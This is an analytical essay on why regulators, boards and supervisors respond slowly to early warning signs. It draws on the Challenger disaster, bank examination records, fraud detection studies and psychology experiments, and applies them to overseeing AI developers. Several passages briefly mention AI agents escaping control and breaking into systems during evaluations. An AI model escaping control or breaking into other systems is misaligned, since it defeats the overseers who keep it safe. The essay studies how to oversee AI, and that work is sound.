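Even officials with no reason to go easy on a company may each see only part of the evidence. If two agencies each know of only one of the two signs in the worked example, each will put the probability at 14% and do nothing, although the two signs together raise it to 57%. The officials who kept closing the file made the same mistake. Each agency may also assume that the other is dealing with the company.

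American bank supervision was divided in this way. According to Pike and Thomson, in 1992 the Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks, the Federal Reserve supervised the holding companies that owned them, and other agencies supervised savings and loans and credit unions. Warning signs about AI developers are also spread among state emergency offices, attorneys general, testing institutes and the EU AI Office.

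If fragmentation explains why agencies hold back, pooling their files should change their decision even without new evidence or incentives. Pooling would not have helped in Ohio, where the savings and loan division had its own examiners' warnings and still waited. Merging agencies does not always help either, because a single body can make the same mistake everywhere. Badev and colleagues also note that centralising decisions can have drawbacks when supervisors have different preferences and institutions.

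The law may also require more proof than an early sign can provide. An overseer with a threshold of 5% has good reason to act at a probability of 14%, but a court that decides on the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%. Officials who expect to lose may stop investigating, which leaves them with even less evidence. They would probably act sooner if the law made the company supply the evidence. In the United States, a drug's maker must test it and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse to let it go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. An attorney general needs evidence to bring a case, but the FDA can keep a drug off the market because evidence is missing.

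They doubt that the system would transfer easily to AI. Drug regulators know which product they are regulating, can see when a company runs a trial, and have established ways of measuring most of the likely harms. Frontier AI is hard to define as a product, and nobody knows the full range of its harms, so a developer that had to prove its model safe would have no accepted test to pass.

A demanding standard of proof also protects harmless companies, and legislators may have chosen it for that reason. But an overseer does not always have to prove that a disaster is likely. If the law requires companies to report incidents, the overseer only has to prove that a company failed to report one. This is much easier to prove, and the overseer can do it while the company is still easy to restrain.

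### Normalisation of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes an organisation that had most of the relevant evidence and followed its own rules. NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept damage to the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the space shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a seal. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a safe margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with erosion, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. In 1985, gas burned through a primary seal on one flight and began to erode the backup, but shuttle flights continued. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a booster joint failed and all seven of Challenger's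 crew died.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each anomaly that people tolerate becomes the baseline for judging the next. For illustration, suppose a team investigates only when damage is more than 20% worse than the worst it has already accepted. Ten successive increases of 20% would make the damage about six times as bad without starting an investigation. People who judge this way are likely to react to a sudden jump but overlook an equally large change that arrives in small steps. A newcomer who compared the latest damage with the original design would object at once.

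By Vaughan's account, these engineers believed the flights were acceptably safe, whereas Kane's officials concealed a danger they knew about. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers did recommend waiting for warmer weather, but NASA managers challenged their data and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. The company's head of engineering later testified that he had felt he had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to show that it was safe.

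Revising a baseline is often right, because a safe flight with a damaged seal is some evidence that the damage is tolerable. But Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and the 24 successes before it are compatible with a failure rate as high as 12% per flight, at 95% confidence. The engineers could reasonably have become a little less worried after each flight, but not as confident as they were. A company could likewise come to regard escapes by its agents as routine. OpenAI has counted more than 80 losses of control, but establishing whether this happened there would require records of how staff judged the early and later incidents.

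### From warning to response

Scholars of surprise attacks have studied the same problem in governments. In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) examined what American officials knew before the Japanese attack of December 1941. They had broken Japan's diplomatic code and had many indications that war was close. But the signals that pointed to Hawaii were mixed with many more that pointed elsewhere, such as to South-East Asia, or to nothing at all. She called the irrelevant material noise, and it was easy to separate from the relevant signals only after the attack.

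Collecting more information can make warnings harder to find. If Anthropic had searched its 140,000 evaluation runs with a filter that caught all three break-ins and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless runs, staff would have had to check about 1,400 false alerts to find the break-ins. Unlike fragmentation, noise can hide a pattern even from someone who has every relevant report. Noise explains why warnings get lost, but in many cases officials received the warning and understood it.

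Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that some intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders interpret it according to what they already expect, and each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders begin to ignore their warnings. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues may soon treat the objections as routine. His argument is partly a defence of overseers, but it cannot settle whether they fail more often than the harm from errors justifies.

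In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, Alexander George and Jane Holl (1997) asked why governments often do nothing after receiving a warning. They argued that better warnings may not help, because taking a warning seriously can force leaders to make decisions they would rather avoid. Leaders then have a motive to doubt the warning or ask for more evidence.

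In the decision rule, the drawbacks of intervening affect the threshold but should not affect p, the probability of danger. George and Holl describe people who lower p because acting would be unpleasant. If they are right, officials who have a reversible measure with few drawbacks should find the same evidence more convincing than officials who can only close the company. This is difficult to check from records, since leaders seldom write down a probability, and someone who says the evidence is weak may think instead that the response would fail. Calling a case a missed opportunity also requires showing that some available action would probably have worked.

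### When officials fear a miss more

Drug regulators have the opposite incentives. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes how the FDA guards its reputation for protecting the public. The agency's best-known success was keeping thalidomide off the American market. When an approved drug injures people, doctors can identify the patients, journalists report on them and legislators ask who approved it. People who die while a good drug awaits approval are much harder to identify. Officials therefore expect more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one.

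Suppose approving a dangerous drug (a miss) is three times as bad for the public as blocking a safe one (a false alarm). Officials should then block a drug only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 25%. But an official who feels only a quarter of the harm from a false alarm has a threshold of about 8%, and so would block a drug with a 14% chance of being dangerous, even though the public would be better off having it. Officials' incentives change when the people waiting for a drug make themselves visible. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients and their supporters protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency allowed earlier access to experimental treatments.

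Carpenter and Ezell say that a drug regulator probably requires stronger evidence than a company would before it lets a product go on sale. The regulator's standard may not be too high, since companies also have reasons to ask for too little evidence, and Carpenter and Ezell do not judge whether approval regulation is efficient. But the drug case rules out a general law that institutions give warnings too little weight. The incentive theories predict that overseers will do so only where a missed danger is less harmful, relative to a false alarm, for the overseer than for the public.

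By that test, a developer's board is the overseer most likely to hold back. If it delays a release without good reason, the company loses customers and staff within weeks, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. Testing institutes have a similar problem, since they depend on developers for access and could lose access to the next model after a false alarm. The EU AI Office has less excuse for inaction now that the Commission can restrict models, and people can blame it if it fails to act on a real danger. But European users would notice at once if it took away a product they relied on.

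An elected attorney general's incentive to sue probably changes after the first public incident. Before it, a lawsuit looks like an attack on a successful employer, and few voters would blame the attorney general for a danger they had never heard of. Afterwards, suing may be popular and inaction hard to defend. The theory therefore predicts too little action before an incident and possibly too much after it. This is a problem for early warning because the incident may be the harm that someone should have prevented.

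As the potential harm grows, the public's loss from a miss can keep rising after the official's has reached its limit, because officials can lose their jobs and reputations only once. If the official in the opening example already faces the worst personal penalty when L is 20C, the official's threshold stays at 17% even if L rises to 1,000C, while the public's threshold falls from 5% to 0.1%. Nobody has measured how officials who oversee AI developers weigh these losses, but if their penalties have a ceiling, they will underweight signs of a catastrophe more than signs of an ordinary accident.

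## Experiments: how people judge gradual escalation and fast growth

Officials who have nothing to lose by acting may still misread a warning sign. Psychologists can test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts in different forms. The normalisation of deviance would suggest that people object less to misconduct that grows in small steps than to the same misconduct all at once. If so, overseers will be slowest to react to companies that become dangerous gradually. The best-known experiment on this found a large effect, but one of its two authors no longer stands by it.

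### Gradual escalation

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, paid 76 people, most of them students, to check estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. In each of 16 rounds, the checkers saw a photograph of the jar and could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. Half of the checkers saw estimates that stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that climbed by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the group that had seen a jump approved 24%.

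The payments were designed to mimic an auditor's conflict of interest. Checkers earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one estimate in ten and fined them $5 if it was off by more than 10%. Approving an obviously inflated estimate of $14 earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents, so it paid slightly more than rejecting it. That may be why many people approved such estimates, but it can't explain the gap between the groups, because both faced the same payments.

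In a second experiment, with 74 people, the gap was 43% to 12%. Gino and Bazerman then asked the checkers for their own estimates and paid them only for accurate ones. The gradual group's average was $11.14 and the other group's was $10.23. On these figures, people in the gradual group had come to see a little more money in the jar, but many had also signed for an amount they did not believe. (The paper's significance test for the approvals counts 200 judgements, although 74 people judging two rounds make 148. A gap of that size would be significant with 148 as well.)

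Max Bazerman has since "lost faith in the paper's claims". In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record where their data came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and had not confirmed its results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he had neither the raw data nor the data needed to reproduce the findings.

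Harvard's investigation concluded that Gino had manipulated data in at least four other studies, according to GBH's *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies it, and GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reports her saying that everybody in her field handled data in much the same way. The disputed papers date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so they do not include the 2009 penny-jar paper. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct, according to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*. She has asked him to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider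 Ruling*. None of this shows that anything was wrong with the 2009 data. The failed replication and the missing data are better reasons not to rely on the paper.

An experiment with professionals also gives it little support. Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, gave practising financial controllers and executive MBA students the chance to misreport a company's earnings. They were willing to do so when the chief financial officer was kind to staff and relaxed about earnings, whether or not they had broken a minor rule beforehand. Auditors then judged the executives' decisions under the same conditions. The minor breach made no difference to the auditors, so they showed no special leniency towards gradual misconduct. They saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer was harsh, although executives had been willing to misreport under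 the kind one.

Whether a small breach is a useful warning depends on how often it leads to a larger one. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) presents evidence that people can talk themselves out of their moral objections as their acts gradually worsen. The executives' behaviour suggests that this does not happen everywhere, so an overseer should not assume that every minor breach will lead to a larger one.

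Better evidence supports the more general idea that people judge a case against the ones they have seen recently. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues had people decide whether proposed scientific studies were ethical. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject harmless ones. If standards also move the other way, an official who has spent a summer reading about AI agents breaking into other companies may hardly notice a smaller lapse. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) found something similar outside the laboratory when they studied remarks about the weather, picked out from more than 2 billion social media posts. Americans stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them, and seemed to compare the weather with roughly the previous two to eight years. This finding may not apply to overseers,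 who have a duty to detect trends, unlike people posting about the weather.

### Fast growth

The evidence that people underestimate compound growth is much stronger. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to predict by intuition how short series of numbers would continue. One series was a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. It nearly triples every year, so after five more years it would reach about 22,000. Someone who kept adding the last annual increase, 93, would predict 613, about 3% of the right answer. Wagenaar and Sagaria report that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, which for this series is 2,200. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve people's answers, and those who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better.

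Economists have since found the same error, which they call exponential growth bias, in household finance. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found in American survey data that people who underestimate compound interest more also borrow more and save less. This is a correlation, although they controlled for many other household characteristics. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. In a later laboratory experiment, they found that people were overconfident both in their ability to work out answers with a spreadsheet and in their own answers, which gives them little reason to use one.

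Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) ran three studies in the United States in late March, when COVID-19 infections were rising fast. Participants described the growth as if it were roughly linear. Participants whom the researchers told to avoid this error gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and, as a result, supported social distancing more.

Suppose an AI developer doubles in size every four months. An official who sees it double once and expects it to keep adding the same amount will predict that it will be four times its original size after a year, when it will actually be eight times. After two years, the prediction is seven times and the actual figure is 64. Even if the official's estimate of p is sound, the plan to wait for more evidence will be based on a two-year forecast that is about a ninth of the company's real size.

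These experiments test whether people can extend a growth curve, and the "correct" answer assumes that the growth rate stays constant. Companies run out of customers, money or computing power, so someone who guesses below that answer may be allowing for those limits. An overseer also has analysts who can do the calculation. The tendency to underestimate growth is most dangerous when nobody asks the analysts, for example when a board decides in a few minutes that a problem can wait until its next annual review.

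### Loyalty to an earlier decision

In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Some chose which of two divisions would receive extra research money, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen. The students then found out whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million, while those whose predecessor had chosen it gave it about $9 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment. A 2012 meta-analysis of many later studies, by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that people responsible for the original decision were on average more likely to persist with it.

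F. David Schoorman (1988) looked for the same tendency in real personnel files. He collected performance ratings of 354 clerical workers in a large public organisation and asked each worker's supervisor whether they had taken part in the decision to hire or promote that worker. Supervisors who had supported the decision gave higher ratings than those who had taken no part, and supervisors who had been overruled gave lower ones. He didn't assign workers to supervisors at random, so the ratings may partly reflect real differences in performance. For example, a supervisor who opposed a candidate might have spotted a weakness.

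A board that appointed its chief executive is in the same position as the supervisors who supported the hire. Suppose, using the worked example's invented numbers, that a chief executive gives a regulator a false answer, which has a likelihood ratio of 8. If directors who are loyal to their own choice treat the ratio as 4, they will put the probability of danger at 7.5% instead of 14%, and they will do nothing if their threshold is 10%. A director who opposed the appointment may make the opposite mistake, so the chair should not treat that director's alarm as neutral evidence. A board can still dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023, but directors who made the appointment probably need stronger evidence than an outsider would.

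### Hindsight and outcome bias

People who look back at an overseer's decision tend to be too harsh. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. In another experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still overestimated its probability. Jieying Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated that experiment with 890 people and found the same bias.

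Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. In one of their cases, a doctor recommends a heart operation that 8% of patients do not survive. Undergraduates rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. Most of those asked said that the outcome should not count. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) confirmed the effect in a preregistered replication with nearly 700 people. Outcome bias may not extend to every kind of judgement, though. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a related finding, that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems, but their main analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not support it.

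Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) ran the experiment closest to an overseer's situation. They asked some people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and three-quarters said that a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Others considered parallel evidence in a scenario where a flood had already happened, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. Under these conditions, an overseer could make a decision that most people would have approved at the time and still be found negligent later.

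Some of the apparent tendency to underweight warnings must therefore come from the people who study disasters, who already know the outcome. To correct for this, researchers have to find what the overseer wrote before the outcome or ask assessors who do not know it. They cannot simply discount every criticism by the same amount, because some overseers really were negligent.

### What reduces the errors, and whether professionals make them

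The simplest remedy for gradual escalation is to show officials the whole record, so that they compare the latest incident with the original standard instead of with last month's incident. The case for this is mainly theoretical, since the experiment that would best support it failed to replicate. Warning people about the problem is probably not enough, because in a version of Levari's experiment with coloured dots, participants' standards still moved when he warned them and paid them to be consistent. A written standard, which does not depend on anyone's memory, seems more promising.

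The evidence for using new reviewers is stronger. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks whose senior managers had left went on to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. Bad loans may have driven the managers out, but the pattern fits Staw's students, who were less generous towards a predecessor's failure. However, new reviewers don't know what happened before, and an official who opens a new file after each incident never gets beyond the first 14%. New reviewers should therefore continue the existing file.

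Describing growth differently also helps people judge it. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) asked people how many infections a public health measure would prevent, and most gave answers that were far too low. They did better when given doubling times instead of daily growth rates. When asked how much time the measure would gain, the typical participant got it right. A report to a board could say that a developer doubles in size every four months, and that after a year's delay the board would face a company eight times as large.

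Most of these experiments used students or paid volunteers who worked alone, risked little and never saw the company again. Experience does not reliably remove the errors. *Ethical Fading*, an article by the law firm Cooley, describes an experiment in which people acting as auditors for a company's sellers valued it 30% higher than those acting for its buyers. It reports similar results for auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) found hindsight bias in 167 American federal magistrate judges, who were more likely to call an appeal ruling predictable if they had read that it was the actual outcome.

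Deliberating in a group does not reliably help either. Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer (1996) reviewed studies comparing groups with individuals and found that groups reduced some errors and made others worse, depending on the task and on how they reached a decision. If most directors start with the same loyalty to a chief executive, discussion may only make them more confident. Asking each director to write down a probability before the meeting would at least preserve any disagreement and leave a record of what they thought before they knew the outcome.

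## Supervisory records: how early banking and securities regulators recognise trouble

American bank examiners rate every commercial bank, including the thousands that never fail, before anyone knows which ones will fail. Their records are therefore the best available test of whether overseers notice trouble early.

### What bank examiners see, and when

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of these banks failed, meaning that the authorities closed them and either liquidated them or sold them to another bank.

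Examiners usually visit a bank every 12 or 18 months, go through its loan files and talk to its staff. They then give it a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). CAMELS stands for the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 2 means "satisfactory", and at any time about 89% of banks have a 1 or a 2.

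Correia and colleagues used the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings predict failure. If one bank that will fail in a given period and one that will not are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the forecast assigns the higher risk to the bank that fails, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect forecast 100%.

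They fitted each forecast to data from earlier years and tested it on data from later years. The accounting figures in these forecasts are a bank's profits and its reliance on expensive funding, both of which it reports publicly every quarter.

| Forecast based on | Failure within 1 year | Failure in 2–3 years | Failure in 4–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | 96% | 76% | 66% |
| Loan growth alone | 72% | 67% | 74% |
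| Accounting figures | 93% | 81% | 72% |
| Accounting figures and loan growth | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Rating, accounting figures and loan growth | 96% | 86% | 79% |

Examiners recognise a bank that is about to fail. In the last year before failure, 70% of ratings were a 5 and only 7% were a good rating of 1 or 2. But over the last five years before failure, 52% of ratings were still good. If each year contributed equally to that figure, about 63% were good in the first four of those years. Four or five years ahead, the ratings predict failure less well than loan growth alone. In conference slides, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) called the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive".

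A bank rated 2 five years before it failed was not necessarily misrated, because it may have been sound at the time. Comparing the ratings with the accounting figures is a fairer test, since examiners had those figures too. This comparison suggests that the ratings did not reflect everything the figures implied about the years ahead. Such signs long predate modern supervision. According to *Bank Failures* (2026), American national banks that failed between 1863 and 1934 already looked weaker than the survivors five years before they failed.

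In the examiners' defence, the designers of the rating system meant the worst scores for banks likely to fail immediately or soon, so an examiner who gives a 2 to a profitable bank with risky plans may be using the scale as intended. Examiners also help make the accounting figures accurate. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of lowering its previously reported capital. When Correia and colleagues repeated the forecast from accounting figures without these revisions, its accuracy hardly changed. But banks might report less honestly in the first place if they did not expect an examiner to check.

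The 96% at one year is less impressive than it looks. Rimmy Tomy (2026), who discussed the paper at the same conference, called prediction a year ahead a low bar, because simple accounting ratios have long predicted companies' bankruptcies about as well. She also suggested that supervisors might protect their reputations by giving a 5 only once failure was obvious to outsiders. The rating and the failure are also not fully independent, because the authorities that rate a bank usually decide when it closes. Of 557 banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the day the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation prefers to close banks. When Correia and colleagues revised *Supervising Failing Banks* in July 2026, they removed from the abstract the claim that supervisors anticipate most failures with a high degree of accuracy. They now write that closures rest on hard information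 about a bank's capital, some of which supervision itself produces.

A high AUC is also compatible with a great many false alarms. At any time, about 29 in 10,000 banks were within a year of failing. An alarm based on ratings can catch close to 90% of these, or 26 banks, if supervisors accept that it will wrongly flag about 5% of the others, or roughly 500 banks. Only about one alarm in 20 would then be right. A stricter alarm that caught 22 of the 29 would flag fewer than 100 others. Four to five years ahead, an alarm so strict that it catches only a tenth of the failing banks is still right only about 2% of the time, whether it uses ratings or accounting figures. (Some of the other banks it flags fail sooner or later than that, so they are not all sound.)

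Some of these apparent false alarms may be cases where supervision worked. Only about 30% of banks with a rating of 5 failed within the next three years. The other 70% include banks that examiners judged too harshly and banks that recovered because examiners made them raise capital. The ratings alone are not enough to tell the two groups apart. The same problem would arise with an AI developer that improved its safeguards after a warning and then caused no harm.

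### Rapid growth as a sign

Loan growth is the only sign in these records that predicts failure better four to five years ahead than one year ahead. *Failing Banks* (2025), by the same economists, examines it over a longer period, using the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. On average, a failing bank's assets grew by 34% after inflation between ten and three years before its failure, and shrank in the last two years. Most of the growth came from loans, which can take years to go bad. The banks most likely to fail three to five years later were therefore those growing fastest and those shrinking most. In the short term, slow-growing banks were the most likely to fail, so a supervisor looking only for imminent trouble would have learned to regard growth as a good sign.

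Investors made a similar mistake. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2018), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz ranked listed American banks by their loan growth over three years, using data from 1973 to 2014. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter did significantly worse than shares in the slowest-growing quarter. The fast-growing banks became less profitable and set aside more money for bad loans. Mergers did not explain the difference. Fahlenbrach and colleagues concluded that bankers, analysts and investors had all been too optimistic about the new loans. Investors lose their own money when they are wrong, so officials' fear of blame cannot be the whole reason people underrate this sign.

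Most fast-growing banks nevertheless survived. The coefficients in *Supervising Failing Banks* imply that roughly 1.4% of the fastest-growing fifth failed in the fourth or fifth year afterwards, compared with about 0.2% of banks with middling growth. Fast growth was about three times as common among the banks that failed as among the others, so its likelihood ratio is about 3, much lower than the 8 in the worked example. Most banks survived even when they showed a much stronger combination of signs. In *Failing Banks*, 27% of the modern banks that were in the worst 5% for both profits and funding failed within three years, compared with 1% of all banks.

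Supervisors would rarely be justified in stopping a bank's lending because of growth alone. At a probability of 1.4%, the decision rule supports stopping it only if a miss is at least 70 times as bad as a false alarm. An unnecessary extra examination does far less harm, so ordering one could be worthwhile at the same probability.

But supervisors seem to have given growth too little weight even as evidence of risk. Correia and colleagues found that ratings were only slightly worse for fast-growing banks, although these banks had the highest risk of failure over the next five years. The share of banks rated 3 or worse also stayed unusually low from 2000 to 2007, while lending was growing unusually fast. Correia and colleagues offer two explanations. Supervisors may neglect bad outcomes in good times, as investors do, or they may recognise the risk but expect serious economic and political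 consequences from restraining a sound bank. Ratings can't show which explanation is right, because an examiner who misses the risk and one who chooses not to mention it would give the bank the same rating.

### Seeing trouble and acting on it

Once examiners recognise trouble, they usually act. Examinations were 415 days apart on average, but 177 days apart in a bank's last year before failure. More than 80% of failing banks had faced at least one public enforcement action by a federal agency, such as an order to stop an unsafe practice, compared with about 35% of banks that did not fail. The real shares are probably higher, since the data leave out state agencies' actions and confidential warnings.

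These figures make it unlikely that bank supervisors typically see a danger and do nothing, but they do not show that supervisors acted in time. A bank counts towards the 80% whether the order came four years or four weeks before it failed, and Tomy suggests that supervisors may issue these orders too late.

Supervisors also acted against many banks that survived. With 550 failures among 10,000 banks, the two percentages imply that about 440 failing banks and 3,300 others had faced an enforcement action. Nearly nine in ten of the banks that supervisors acted against therefore did not fail. Some may have survived because of the action, and others may have broken rules that had little to do with their solvency. The figures do not suggest that supervisors act only when they are certain.

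Supervisors used the most drastic measure, prompt corrective action, much less often, against about a quarter of failing banks and almost none of the others. The law ties this measure to a bank's reported capital, which falls late. In the last year before failure, 17% of failing banks' quarterly reports still showed them as "well capitalised" and only about a fifth showed them as "critically undercapitalised", although by then seven in ten had a rating of 5. Examiners often knew that a bank was in serious trouble before its reported capital fell low enough to permit the strongest response.

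Some banks also seem to have used their discretion over accounts to keep their reported capital above 2%, the level at which the authorities begin preparing to close a bank. Among weak banks that later corrected their reports, Correia and colleagues found a clear shift from just above that level to just below it. When a rule depends on figures the company supplies, someone needs to be able to check them.

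### The interest-rate shock of 2022

Losses from bad loans emerge gradually, but in 2022 a different danger grew within months as interest rates rose. When rates rise, bonds that pay the old, lower rates lose value, so banks that own many long-term bonds lose money. Depositors with balances above the insurance limit then have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. Silicon Valley Bank held many long-term bonds and had many uninsured deposits, yet it still had an overall rating of 2 when it collapsed in March 2023.

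Gopalan and Granja's *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (2024) uses confidential ratings to find out when examiners responded to each weakness. Bond prices fell before the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, because investors expected the increase, and most banks had disclosed large losses by then. Until that point, examiners had lowered the rating for sensitivity to market risk at about 6% of the banks they inspected, regardless of how exposed the banks were. From the second quarter of 2022, they lowered it at about 16% of the most exposed fifth and 8% of the least exposed. Examiners evidently understood the danger, since they were less likely to downgrade banks that used derivatives, which can protect against rising rates. But they responded to the official rate rise, several months after the losses had appeared in banks' reports.

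Even then the response was narrow. Examiners lowered the scores for liquidity and market risk, but a bank's exposure had no significant effect on its overall rating. Reliance on uninsured deposits did not significantly raise the chance of a downgrade in either 2021 or 2022, although Gopalan and Granja caution that some of their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large response. Accounting rules also affected which losses examiners responded to. From the second quarter of 2022, they responded to bond losses that a bank had to show on its balance sheet. If a bank said it would hold a bond until it matured, it could report the loss in a note instead. Examiners did not respond significantly to these losses until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

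State examiners were no slower than federal ones. Federal examiners have less reason to protect a state's economy, so this suggests that dependence on local banks was not the main cause of the delay. The delay fits better with a habit of waiting for a visible event.

Gopalan and Granja estimate that if downgrades had begun two quarters earlier, banks' unrealised losses at the end of 2022 would have been $9.44 billion lower, a reduction equal to only about 1% of those banks' main capital. The estimate assumes that banks would have responded to an earlier downgrade as they did to the later ones, by moving some money from long-term bonds into cash. An earlier warning of the same strength would therefore have achieved little, and supervisors would have had to demand more drastic changes to reduce the losses substantially.

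Most of the exposed banks survived. Gopalan and Granja cite an estimate by Jiang and colleagues that almost 190 banks could have become insolvent if half their uninsured depositors had left, but only a handful failed in 2023. Some may have survived because regulators had confidentially downgraded them. Gopalan and Granja remark in Chicago Booth's account of their study that regulators are blamed for public failures and get no credit for the ones they prevent.

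In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on serious threats to a bank's safety and give less priority to procedural and documentation shortcomings, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). Examiners may now have more time for dangers like those of 2022, but they may also overlook a small lapse that is the first sign of a large one. The records up to 2023 predate this change, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

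### Who detects deliberate fraud

Bank examiners can read a bank's loan files on site, but securities regulators watch thousands of companies less closely, and a company that commits fraud tries to deceive them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases that a company's own leadership revealed, employees exposed about 17%, journalists 13%, regulators of particular industries another 13%, and auditors about 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main federal regulator of the stock market, exposed only 7%.

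Dyck and colleagues attribute this pattern to people's access to information and to what they stand to gain. Employees learn about a fraud in the course of their work, but they often suffer for reporting it. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where the government is often the victim and American law lets whistleblowers keep part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without that opportunity. The two groups of industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not account for the whole gap.

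The 2010 study includes only alleged frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed or how often employees accuse an innocent company. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the number of hidden frauds using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, regulators and investors looked at these companies more closely than usual.

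Suppose Andersen's clients were committing fraud at the same rate, f, as other companies. If people normally detect a share d of frauds, the share of other companies caught is d × f. If the extra scrutiny raised detection to s, the share of Andersen's clients caught is s × f. Dividing the first share by the second cancels f and leaves d/s. Because s can't be more than 100%, d can't be greater than this ratio. Dyck and colleagues found a ratio of about one-third, so at least two-thirds of frauds normally go undetected. They estimate that about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

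If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, the calculation overestimates how much fraud stays hidden. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey (2004) found that Andersen's large clients did not correct their accounts significantly more often than those of other big auditors. This supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest, but does not prove it.

These estimates also show that a clean record provides little reassurance. If 100 of 1,000 large companies are committing fraud, and regulators, journalists and employees expose 33 of them, 67 remain among the 967 companies with clean records. A company with a clean record therefore has a 7% chance of committing fraud, compared with 10% before anyone looked.

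### What carries over to AI developers

The bank records give some reason to expect that AI overseers will recognise danger late. Bank examiners have worked with the same kind of company for generations, can enter its offices, and receive its accounts every quarter in a standard form. Even so, their ratings are much less accurate two to three years ahead than one year ahead. Overseers of AI developers have fewer of these advantages, and they don't yet know how to interpret the warning signs. For example, nobody can say what share of developers with a late incident report go on to cause serious harm.

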